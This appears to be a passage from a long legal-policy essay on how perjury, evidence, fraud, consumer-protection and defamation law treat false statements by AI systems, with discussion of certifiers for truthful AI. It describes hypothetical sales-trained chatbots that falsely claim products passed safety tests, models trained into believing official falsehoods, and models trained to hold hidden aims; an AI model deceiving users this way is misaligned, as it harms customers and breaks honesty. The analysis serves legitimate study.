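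A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. It held that a witness's state of mind matters only to whether he believes his answer, not to whether he hopes it will mislead. If an answer doesn't address the question, the lawyer should notice and ask again. Evans and colleagues similarly suggest asking an AI system follow-up questions, but most customers, unlike lawyers, aren't trained to spot an evasive answer.

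Perjury law therefore fits the view of philosophers who think that a lie requires disbelief but no intention to deceive. The frightened witness in Carson's example could be guilty of perjury even though he doesn't want anyone to believe his false testimony. Bronston may well have wanted to deceive, but he was not guilty of perjury.

An AI system can't commit perjury. The federal statute covers persons who have taken an oath, and the Federal Rules of Evidence require an oath in a form designed to impress the duty of truthfulness on the witness's conscience. Even if Congress extended the statute to software, a prosecutor would have to prove that the system disbelieved its answer, so a system that had come to believe a profitable falsehood would not be guilty.

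A person who repeats an AI system's falsehood under oath is usually innocent of perjury too, if he believed it. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a lawsuit over a Minnesota law on AI-made election fakes, a misinformation expert submitted a declaration under penalty of perjury. He had drafted it with help from GPT-4o, and it cited two academic articles that didn't exist. The judge excluded the declaration, noting that the citations were fake even if the mistake was innocent. Excluding it didn't require anyone to establish what GPT-4o believed or to show that the expert had lied.

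### AI statements in court

Courts control AI falsehoods mainly by holding the people who present them responsible. Lawyers who sign a filing in a federal civil case certify under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents, so they can't excuse a fake precedent by saying that a chatbot invented it. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers over invented citations, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

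Officials have so far seen little need for special rules on AI in court filings. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* reports that Judge Leonie Brinkema said in June 2026 that her division in Virginia planned no standing orders on AI, but that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), papers for an October meeting of the federal civil rules committee advised against adding an AI certification to Rule 11 because courts already have the tools they need.

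These duties work because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes. An AI system's conclusion offered as evidence, such as that a face in a video matches the defendant's, is harder to check. If an expert witness relies on the system, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side calling the expert to show that the methods are reliable. If the witness only operated the system, the rule doesn't clearly apply.

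A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. In May 2025 the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The first draft applied to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert witness and that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. It exempted the output of simple scientific instruments such as thermometers. Critics objected that the draft could still cover location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit, and that poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts they would need.

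On 7 May 2026, the committee declined to advance the rule. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the redraft that committee members preferred. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", but still covers only output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. Anyone offering such output would have to warn the other side and show that it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. Showing this would ordinarily require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

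Under the redraft, a judge would consider how the system produced its answer: whether the training data suited the case, whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether it had been tested in similar circumstances. If nobody can explain a system's result, the court should usually exclude it, unless an expert can explain the training and show a low error rate. The redraft doesn't refer to anything the system believes, so it is closer to a truthfulness standard than to perjury law, though it concerns the reliability of the method and not the truth of each statement.

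The rule may never take effect. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* put it more than three years away at the earliest. Experts discussed the redraft with the committee on 15 October, and Baker Botts reports that they struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

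Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, which is to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems. The abstract of his forthcoming article appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, because that is hearsay, but no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Under Bellin's proposal, courts would still admit some AI statements, since the hearsay rules have many exceptions.

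Furman's committee thought the hearsay rule probably didn't fit AI, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The difficulty is real, because when a court excludes what a neighbour said, the party can call the neighbour to testify, but it can't put ChatGPT under oath. Still, excluding ChatGPT's verdict on who committed a crime seems better than letting a jury hear it untested, and many hearsay exceptions already admit statements by people who never testify. The exceptions would need adapting, because some of them rely on human motives for telling the truth. For example, one admits statements so damaging to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would make them only if they were true, an assurance that a chatbot's confession wouldn't carry.

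Neither proposal would stop the customer from showing a court her conversation with the shop's chatbot. She would offer it to prove what the chatbot told her, not that the product passed. Whether she could win anything depends on the law of fraud and misrepresentation.

### Fraud when nobody chose the words

A fraud claim requires a guilty mind, but the speaker need not know the truth. In *Derry v. Peek* (1889), Britain's House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without believing it, or recklessly, not caring whether it is true. A human bullshitter can therefore commit fraud. A sales-trained chatbot that claims a pass regardless of the facts would fit the definition rather well if the law treated it as a person. Since the law doesn't, the customer has to show that someone else had the guilty mind.

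Suppose three shops use chatbots that falsely claim their kettles passed a safety test. The first shop instructed its chatbot to say so, which is ordinary fraud with the chatbot as the means. The second trained its chatbot to make sales. Nobody there knows what it tells customers or intends them to rely on a false claim, so a fraud suit will probably fail. The third shop did the same, but customers have since complained about the claim, and the manager has left the chatbot running because sales are good. He now knows about the falsehood, and a court could infer that he wants customers to keep relying on it.

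The law thus gives the second shop a reason not to read its own transcripts. Courts limit this advantage by treating wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A manager who deletes complaints unread because he suspects what they contain might meet that test, but one who never thought about the matter would not, even if his shop has a large share of the market.

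Companies raise a further problem, because the relevant knowledge may be spread among several people. One employee may know only that the kettle failed, and another only what the chatbot says. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew. But US courts have generally been unwilling to establish an intention to deceive by combining what different employees knew. Combining an employee's knowledge with a goal that exists only in a chatbot's training would be even stranger.

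In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge mattered when computer programs made trades at about 250 times the market price. The case concerned the law of mistake, not fraud. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, because it always did the same thing in the same circumstances. That approach works badly for a language model, because the people who trained it did not write its sentences and may know nothing about the subject of a particular falsehood.

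Recent prosecutions have often avoided this difficulty because a person wrote the false statement. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. They allege that he claimed AI was completing customers' purchases when workers abroad were completing them by hand. If the allegations are true, Saniger lied about an AI system, and prosecutors can prove what he knew in the usual way, from his messages and company records.

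### Laws that don't require intent

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) did concern a chatbot's own words. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy ruled out applying after travel, and the airline refused the refund. Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

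Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that another page gave the correct policy. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't.

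Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show only that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that he lost money by reasonably relying on its answer. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning fits the second kettle shop, because not knowing what your chatbot tells customers is a poor defence to a charge of carelessness.

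The need to prove a loss makes this remedy weak against small, widespread falsehoods. If a chatbot cheats 100,000 customers of $5 each, the total loss is half a million dollars, but hardly any of them will sue. A customer whose unsafe kettle hasn't yet caught fire may struggle to prove much loss.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it without waiting for anyone to suffer a loss. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the business meant to deceive anyone. In 2025 it used this power against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was 53% accurate in independent testing. People wrote Workado's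 claim, but the same legal test would apply if a chatbot had written it.

The ban also covers misleading truths, which the narrow truthfulness standard permits. The FTC could find deception in an accurate list of the other tests that the kettle passed. The ban also doesn't excuse a business whose AI system couldn't have recognised the falsehood, but the negligent-falsehood rule would.

Evans and colleagues were right that many laws against falsehood require an intention to deceive, but customers in a shop are better protected than that suggests. The larger gaps are that Section 5 of the FTC Act applies only to commerce, individuals can't sue under it, and the FTC pursues a small fraction of possible cases. A free chatbot that misinforms a student about history probably hasn't sold him anything or caused a loss that a court would compensate. Defamation law covers false statements that damage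 someone's reputation and has its own rules about fault.

### Two proposals for filling the gaps

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), accept that current AI systems lack intentions in the human sense. They worry that people could use such systems to escape liability where the law requires intent, so they would apply objective standards. A court could presume that the user of an AI system intends its reasonably foreseeable results, or it could require reasonable care regardless of intent. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the system would have to meet the standard, since the system can't pay damages.

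Presuming intent from foreseeable results goes too far for general-purpose chatbots. If a model makes a billion statements a year and one in a thousand is false, its developer can foresee about a million false statements, but not which ones. Treating that foresight as intent would bring the developer closer to fraud each time the model made up someone's birthday, however hard the developer had worked to prevent such errors. Criminal punishment would be particularly hard to justify on that basis, because it condemns people for what they chose to do.

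A duty of reasonable care avoids this problem, but courts would have to decide what care is reasonable. They could compare a chatbot with a competent human adviser, with other chatbots, or with what its developer could have achieved at an acceptable cost. Comparing it with other chatbots would excuse errors that the whole industry makes. Courts already make similar choices when judging whether a car or drug has a defective design, so the difficulty is more a reason to expect slow, expensive lawsuits than to reject the duty.

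Ayres and Balkin also argue that the law often requires a guilty mind so that people don't stay silent for fear of making an honest mistake. AI programs don't feel this fear, but their developers do and could respond by blocking whole subjects, such as medicines, which would also block correct answers.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell propose a broader duty in *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024). Their concern is careless speech, their term for confident, plausible text that contains subtle errors, oversimplifies, or leaves out important information or sources. They argue that many such answers together gradually damage science, education and public debate, though a single one may hurt nobody. They found several duties to tell the truth in European law, but these mostly bind particular professions, industries or public bodies. Their proposed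 duty would require the providers of language models, including general-purpose ones, to reduce careless speech.

This duty would help the misinformed student, whom fraud and consumer law largely do not protect. It wouldn't require proof that a particular answer caused a particular loss, which is sensible if the damage builds up over millions of conversations. But it would be harder to apply than the rule against negligent falsehoods, because it covers omissions, which Evans and colleagues left out of their standard as too hard to assess. A regulator could start with the clearest cases, such as invented references, which anyone can check.

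In the United States, a general duty of truth would also face a constitutional challenge. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. The justices in the majority distinguished that law from laws on perjury and fraud, which are narrower or tied to some specific harm. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output has the same protection as a person's speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at all.

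## How have courts treated defamation by AI systems?

A false claim can also hurt someone who took no part in the conversation. Suppose the shop's chatbot tells customers that the owner of a rival firm was convicted of fraud. Customers who believe it may be no worse off, but the owner loses sales and perhaps some friends. Defamation law lets him sue over what the chatbot told other people.

### What a claimant has to prove

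In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) lists the five elements of a defamation claim in Delaware. The statement must be defamatory, meaning that it tends to damage a reputation. The speaker must have published it to a third party, it must refer to the plaintiff, the third party must understand its defamatory character, and there must be an injury. Communicating the statement to one other person counts as publishing it. A true statement isn't defamation in US law, even if it damages someone's reputation.

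American plaintiffs also have to show fault, and how much depends on who they are. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court required public officials to prove "actual malice", and it later extended the rule to other public figures. Actual malice means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it has nothing to do with spite. Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a reckless speaker is one who seriously doubted the statement and published it anyway. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of actual malice, a higher standard than civil cases usually require. *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) lets states choose what fault private plaintiffs must prove, as long as they require some, and most states have chosen negligence, which is easier to prove.

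If a newspaper accuses a baker and a senator of taking bribes because its editors believed a forged bank statement that nobody there checked, the baker can win a defamation suit but the senator can't. In the baker's case, the court asks whether a careful publisher would have discovered the error, which resembles a truthfulness standard. The rule for the senator is closer to an honesty standard because it depends on what the editors believed. Neither comparison is exact, since the baker must also show harm, which Evans and colleagues left out of their truthfulness standard, and the senator can also win if an editor seriously doubted the accusation without firmly disbelieving it.

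### Five cases

The claimants in the cases below sued the companies behind the AI systems. Three of the cases concern AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. Four of the cases were brought in the US, where a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers only whether they would support a claim. Summary judgment comes after the two sides have exchanged evidence in discovery, and it ends a case if nothing is left for a trial to settle.

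| Case | What the system said | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | A radio host faced accusations of embezzlement | Summary judgment for OpenAI, 19 May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google (Minnesota) | The state's attorney general had sued a solar company | Back in state court after a procedural dispute |
| Two publishers v. Google (Munich, 26 O 869/26) | A publisher was known for dubious business practices | Injunction against Google, 28 May 2026, under appeal |
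| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | An activist had assaulted women and had a criminal record | Motion to dismiss denied, 24 July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google (federal court, Illinois) | An author was serving a life sentence for murder | Motion to dismiss denied in part, 14 September 2026 |

The Minnesota case has produced the least law. Wolf River and four of its officers sued in March 2025. They allege that none of the pages the Overview linked to had reported a lawsuit by the attorney general, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*. Google moved the case to federal court, but Reason's *Large Libel Models* reports that the federal judge sent it back because Google had missed a deadline. The case could become the best American test of negligence, since a local business has a good chance of counting as a private plaintiff.

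As of October 2025, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PPC Land's *Activist Sues Google Over AI Generated False Claims in Second Tech Lawsuit*. The two 2026 US rulings in the table only allow the plaintiffs to continue their cases.

### Do readers take an AI answer as fact?

A statement can't damage anyone's reputation if no sensible reader would take it as fact, and AI companies have relied heavily on this point. In the Georgia case, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that Walters wasn't a party to the suit.

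The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as a statement of actual facts. Riehl had received "flat-out fictional responses" from ChatGPT before and had read several warnings about inaccurate output. ChatGPT had also replied that it couldn't provide the information he wanted. Gibson Dunn, the firm that defended OpenAI, reports that the judge also agreed that Walters could not recover damages.

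Google cited this ruling in James Keene's case in Illinois, without much success. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes Judge Thomas Durkin's opinion at length. Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs, and later helped the FBI gather evidence in prison against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall. According to Keene, three Overviews in May and June 2025 included the claim that he was serving life without parole, in one case for the murders of three women. Two appeared for a search about his net worth, and the third for a search about whether he was still alive.

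Google argued that its Overviews are only starting points and carry a warning that they may include mistakes. Keene replied that his lawyer's own searches had produced no such warning, and Durkin left that dispute for later. He also distinguished the Georgia case, because Riehl had asked a chatbot to do a piece of work and had seen many signs that it was unreliable, whereas someone who types a name into Google is looking for facts. Each Overview linked to a Wikipedia page that didn't contain the false claim. Google thought readers could easily check the link, but Durkin thought a citation makes most people feel they needn't check.

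Durkin let the claim proceed on these three Overviews but not on a fourth. The fourth said that Keene had a drug trafficking conviction, which was at least close to the truth.

His view of ordinary readers is more convincing than Google's. Even a prominent warning does little good if it appears on every answer. Suppose that 1 in 50 Overviews accusing someone of a crime is wrong. A landlord who takes the warning fully into account will still think it 98% likely that the man applying for his flat is a criminal, and will choose another tenant. Riehl had reasons to distrust one particular answer, which is much more useful than knowing that any answer might be wrong.

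The Munich court had to decide whose statement an Overview is. People had searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond together with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results*, the Overview said the company was known for dubious business practices, including subscription traps and content that paying customers could not access. The Overview had confused the publishers with other firms.

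Search engines have some protection when they merely list what others have written, as ASIS International's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) notes. The court refused to extend that protection to the Overview because it made new claims that appeared nowhere in the search results. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for other people's content, doesn't cover text that an AI system generates. Their argument seems right when a system invents an accusation, since nobody else has made it, but it is weaker when an Overview accurately summarises a false newspaper story.

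The Munich court only had to attribute the words to Google, because a German court can order someone to stop making a false statement without finding them at fault. An American plaintiff seeking damages still has to show that someone was careless or worse.

### Looking for fault inside a company

Walters also lost on fault. He argued in effect that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a system it knew would sometimes make things up. As Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, the judge replied that this would be strict liability, meaning liability without fault, and that Georgia requires negligence.

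The rule against negligent falsehoods that Evans and colleagues propose would probably have been harder on ChatGPT. A court deciding whether a company was negligent looks at its precautions, such as testing and warnings. The proposed rule depends instead on the answer and on whether an AI system could have recognised the error. ChatGPT had no good basis for its answer about Walters, and its other replies to Riehl suggest that a system could have recognised this. So OpenAI could have taken reasonable care even if its system produced a negligent falsehood.

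The judge also classified Walters as at least a limited-purpose public figure, someone who has voluntarily joined public debate on a particular topic. Walters therefore had to prove actual malice too. He pointed out that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could invent things. But this general awareness of mistakes was not enough, because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

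Plaintiffs seldom have direct evidence that a defendant knew a story was false, so courts accept indirect evidence. Adams lists several kinds: the defendant made the story up, ran a story so improbable that only a reckless person would publish it, had a motive, or suspected an error and refused to acknowledge it.

The first two kinds of evidence are much weaker when a language model wrote the story. A reporter who invents a source knows that the source doesn't exist, but a model often invents sources by mistake, and perhaps nobody at the company has read the result. Adams treats the allegation that Google's AI systems fabricated sources as some support for actual malice. At trial, that inference should fail unless the plaintiff shows that someone at Google knew about the fabrications. Motive and a refusal to correct errors are better evidence because they concern people at the company.

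### A chatbot's account of its maker

In the Delaware case, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools made about him between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims that he was convicted of assault in 2001 and that he shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't claim that any of the statements are true. For the purposes of the motion, both sides accepted that Starbuck is a public figure, so he had to allege actual malice. Google also assumed for the motion that an AI system's output can be defamatory, so the ruling doesn't settle that point.

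Starbuck says that Google's AI produced an admission that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" intended to damage people with whom Google's executives disagree politically, which he used to show actual malice. He says it also produced an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, which he used to show publication.

Google replied that Starbuck wanted the court to disbelieve the AI's statements about him but believe its statements about Google. It also argued that he had misused its tools to make them hallucinate, as Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters. Adams rejected both arguments at this stage. She wrote that it was possible the AI could examine its own programming, had found that Google had engineered it to defame people like Starbuck, and had reported this accurately. She called the theory sensational but would not disregard it before discovery.

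Her ruling depends on Delaware's unusually low standard, which requires only that success be conceivable, whereas federal courts require a claim to be plausible. Reason's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) also stresses this point. She said that the court could look at the admissions again after discovery, and did not find that they were reliable.

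In Reason's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), the law professor Eugene Volokh calls such admissions red herrings. He doubts they are evidence of the facts at all, and adds that actual malice concerns what Google knew, not what its AI knew.

Volokh has the better argument. If a Google engineer had written in an email that her team built the model to hurt Starbuck, the email would be strong evidence, because she would have seen the team do it. A language model has no such first-hand knowledge. Its training text probably includes many accusations that technology companies are biased against conservatives, so a confession of bias is a natural way to continue a conversation about that subject. The figure of 2,843,917 users is weak evidence for the same reason. A chatbot normally can't see other people's conversations unless its developer has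 given it access to the records. The number's precision doesn't make it more credible, since the invented shooting also included a precise calibre of handgun.

Adams answered Google's complaint about inconsistency by saying the court would have to assume the AI never told the truth. But even a generally accurate chatbot could be useless on this subject. Its confession is evidence against Google only if it would have been less likely to confess had Google done nothing wrong. Suppose that in conversations like Starbuck's it would confess 60% of the time if Google had rigged it, and 50% of the time if Google hadn't. A confession should then raise a 1% estimate of the chance of rigging to only about 1.2%.

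An expert could estimate the second percentage by asking the same model whether Google had engineered it to *favour* Starbuck, or to damage a left-wing activist whom nobody thinks it has wronged. If the model also answers yes to these questions, its first confession is worthless as evidence. The expert would need the 2025 version of the model, as well as the full transcripts to check for leading questions, which can make a confession far more likely.

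Some of a model's statements about itself do have a factual basis. It might repeat an instruction from the company's prompt, but the prompt itself is better evidence, and Starbuck's lawyers can demand it in discovery. Training can also give a model an aim that it later reports, as happened with some of the models that Wang and colleagues deliberately trained to misbehave. Even an accurate report of this kind would show only what the model tends to do, because the bias could have come from the training text without any employee wanting or noticing it. A model's account of why it produced a statement is therefore poor evidence of what anyone at the company knew, though it may help a lawyer decide which documents to ask for.

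### When the error comes back after a complaint

Complaints are a sounder basis for both Google cases. Starbuck publicly alerted Google in December 2023 to false statements by Bard, its chatbot at the time. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she told him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He wrote to Google's lawyers on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements in his suit.

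Keene says he complained three times in May and June 2025, and that Google apologised each time and blamed an AI error. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint he filed in October 2026. The complaint alleges that on 15 June 2026, about a year after he complained to Google, an Overview again included the claim that he was serving a life sentence. According to Bot Mutiny, the court treats him as a limited public figure, so he too has to prove actual malice.

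In both cases someone at Google apparently knew of false statements, but under US law the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. At a newspaper this is usually simple, because the editor who reads a letter of complaint can also decide whether to print the story again. No editor approves an AI Overview, so a lawyer may know that a claim is false while the engineers who could suppress it have never heard of the plaintiff.

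Google argued that Starbuck's letters had gone to its legal department and not to the engineers responsible for its AI. Adams would not rule out that the lawyers were among the people responsible, since managing such a system is a team effort. She said Starbuck might win if, for example, the letters had identified the same false statements and reached people who could correct them, and those people had done nothing.

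After a complaint, courts should consider the state of mind of whoever can suppress the claim and decides to leave it up. The model's "knowledge" is irrelevant, and so is the knowledge of an employee who can't change anything. But if courts apply this strictly, a company could protect itself by keeping its complaints department away from its engineers. Courts could prevent that by treating deliberate separation as evidence of recklessness, much as they treat wilful blindness in fraud cases.

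After a complaint, a developer also can't object that it could foresee errors but not which ones, because it knows the false sentence and the victim. If 1,000 people a month search for Keene, and the Overview repeats the murder claim 2% of the time, Google can expect to accuse him falsely about 20 times a month. Google can't predict which readers will see the accusation, but a newspaper doesn't know its readers individually either.

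A company with notice of one falsehood doesn't necessarily have notice of others. Keene's amended complaint also objects to Overviews from 2026 that described him as a successful drug and gun dealer and a former drug "kingpin". An apology for the life-sentence claim shows that Google knew that claim was wrong, but not that it knew he had never sold guns. Still, a long run of serious errors about one man is a reason to doubt a system's next claim about him.

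Companies can fairly say that knowing about an error is easier than removing it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Fortune that preventing false statements is "an honestly difficult problem". He was discussing Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta, in which Starbuck complained that the company's fixes hadn't worked. Retraining a model to stop repeating one false claim may fail or damage its other answers.

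A company can more easily block the output. It could stop showing Overviews for searches on Keene's name, or have a second program reject any draft that mentions a life sentence. But blocking a name also removes accurate information, and people with real convictions would ask for it too, so a company needs time to investigate. That may excuse repeating the false claim within a few days, but it is a poor excuse after a year, particularly if the company has already apologised.

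### Mostly errors

On the evidence so far, most of these falsehoods are not AI lies. The murder claim probably came from confusing Keene with the suspect he informed on, and the Munich Overview confused the publishers with other firms. Google has no obvious interest in people thinking Keene is a murderer, and there is no sign that its training favoured the claim. At most, training may have favoured giving some answer over giving none, as Kalai and colleagues argue for language models in general. That could explain why the Overview gave an answer about Keene, but not why it said he was a murderer.

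Starbuck's theory is the exception. If Google had engineered its AI to damage its executives' political opponents, the statements would be AI lies, and Google would have acted with actual malice. One could test this by asking the AI the same questions about a few hundred activists on both sides who get similar amounts of press coverage. A large difference between the sides would be a reason to inspect the training, though it could also come from the text the model learned from. If there were no difference, the theory would be much less plausible.

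Defamation law and the selection definition give different results because a court looks for harm and fault, while the definition depends on what a process optimised for. The table applies American law to five cases and assumes that the people named in a false statement suffered some harm.

| Falsehood | AI lie? | Could the victim win damages? |
|---|---|---|
| An Overview confuses a private person with a murderer | No | Yes, if the company was negligent |
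| The company knowingly leaves the same error up after a complaint | No | Yes, even if the victim is a public figure |
| A sales-trained chatbot says that a little-known rival faked its safety certificates | Yes | Yes, if the shop was negligent |
| The chatbot says the same about a famous rival, and nobody at the shop suspects it | Yes | Not if the rival counts as a public figure |
| The chatbot says that the shop's own kettle passed its test | Yes | Not for defamation, because it harms nobody's reputation |

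The famous rival's position is the most troubling. The shop's training produced the falsehood and the shop profits from it, but the rival can't prove actual malice because no person at the shop had any belief about the sentence. He could change that by sending the shop a letter, but first he would have to find out what its chatbot says about him in other people's private conversations. Starbuck learned of one claim only because a woman asked him whether it was true.

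## Who would decide what counts as false?

A judge in a defamation case decides whether one statement about one person was false, after both sides have given evidence. Under a truthfulness standard, somebody would have to judge the truth of whatever AI systems say about kettles, medicines or economics. An honesty standard mostly avoids this problem because it concerns only whether a system believes what it says. Whoever judges truth gains influence over what millions of people hear, and that influence will attract people with aims other than accuracy.

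### The party-line objection

When *Truthful AI* appeared in October 2021, one reader argued online that it might do more harm than good. Politicians and company heads who liked the paper could set up prestigious institutions to train and certify truthful AI, and in practice "truthful" would mean agreeing with the party line. Where the party line was plainly false, AI systems would learn to deceive people or come to believe the falsehood themselves. The reader thought training for clicks might eventually have the same result, but these institutions would produce it faster. People would also trust the systems more because respected bodies had certified them.

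Adding an honesty rule could make this worse. Suppose a town's water is polluted, and a captured certifier (one that serves some group's interests) rewards AI systems for saying it is safe. If an inspector also penalises them for saying what they disbelieve, the systems could come to believe the water is safe. This would be strategic delusion, as in the shop example, but with an official in the shop's place.

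Official answers can also remove the warning people get when chatbots disagree. Suppose three chatbots each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 30% of the time, and their errors are independent. Someone who asks all three gets three wrong answers only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If all three instead repeat an official answer that is wrong 10% of the time, each chatbot is much more accurate, but all three are wrong together almost four times as often.

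In *AMA on Truthful AI*, a participant asked how to tell whether politicians and executives inspired by the paper would put more or less pressure on AI systems to believe false things. One respondent thought some regulation was likely anyway, because governments or technology companies would react if AI systems repeatedly deceived people in new ways, especially if existing laws on deception were hard to apply. Another said the paper was meant less for politicians and executives than for researchers who could build on it, so that politicians looking for advice would find people who understood the trade-offs.

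The questioner was largely satisfied, but suspected that rules inspired by the paper would differ little from those that would have come anyway. The prediction about regulation has since proved right. It is a good reason to study truthfulness standards, but a weaker reason to create a body to enforce them, because a government that already wants to control what chatbots say would find such a body useful.

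### Checking systems or checking statements

Evans and colleagues distinguish two jobs such a body might do. A certifier tests an AI system before release and decides whether it is truthful enough. It needs thorough access to the system and some guarantee that the developer releases the version that passed. An adjudicator judges statements that people report after release. It needs records of what the system said and in what context, the capacity to judge many claims, and the power to punish violations.

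A government that wanted to hide the water pollution could abuse either job. If it controlled the certifier, it could add questions about the water to the test and fail every system that answered them correctly. Developers would then train the true answer out of their models. Evans and colleagues call such systems "brainwashed". The public might never notice, because no released chatbot would say that the water was polluted.

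If the government controlled the adjudicator instead, it could punish chatbots for mentioning the pollution. Evans and colleagues fear that such control would allow censorship of individual claims. This censorship would be easier to expose, provided the rulings were public, because a journalist could compare a ruling with a water sample.

An adjudicator can also mislead people through its choice of cases. Suppose two chatbots each make 100 false statements, and the adjudicator rules on 20 by the one its patrons dislike and 2 by the other. All 22 verdicts may be correct, but the disliked chatbot looks ten times worse. In the discussion of the paper, a reader made a similar complaint about fact-checkers, who choose which politicians' claims to examine. One reply was that people should judge such institutions by their overall record compared with the alternatives, rather than by a few bad decisions.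 That works for ordinary errors, but an adjudicator that picks its cases unfairly could still get every verdict right. Checking some statements drawn at random would reveal the bias.

A captured certifier can do much less damage if certification is optional, because developers who fail the test can still release their systems and users can ignore a certificate they no longer trust. Under a mandatory national standard, failing could keep a system off the market, and even honest certifiers might block a new design because they didn't know how to evaluate it. Evans and colleagues also consider standards for a single app store or industry, and organisations that test released systems by trying to get them to state falsehoods, then publish the results. These testers are useful even where people distrust the state, because they can embarrass a developer without having the power to silence its chatbot.

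### Would the safeguards work?

Evans and colleagues would let AI systems express almost any opinion as long as they add suitable caveats. A chatbot could even warn that the adjudicators would probably consider its next statement false, and then make the statement. If a standard bans an opinion regardless of caveats, they see that as a sign that the standard is going wrong. This test is useful because outsiders can apply it without knowing whether the opinion is true.

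However, someone still has to decide which claims need a caveat, and people disagree about what is controversial as well as about what is true. A captured body could let chatbots flatly state that the water is safe, but make them present the claim that it is polluted as a minority view. Residents would hear both claims, but the false one would sound settled. Requiring equal caution on both sides wouldn't help, because chatbots would then have to sound unsure whether the Earth is round.

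Another safeguard is to base judgments on evidence instead of precedent. Evans and colleagues worry that politicians might appoint sympathetic judges whose early rulings then bind later ones. They want evaluators to treat many judgments as provisional and continually review them. They mention a health agency that wanted to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne. If an adjudicator had ruled against that claim early in the pandemic, strict precedent could have kept chatbots from making it after the evidence improved.

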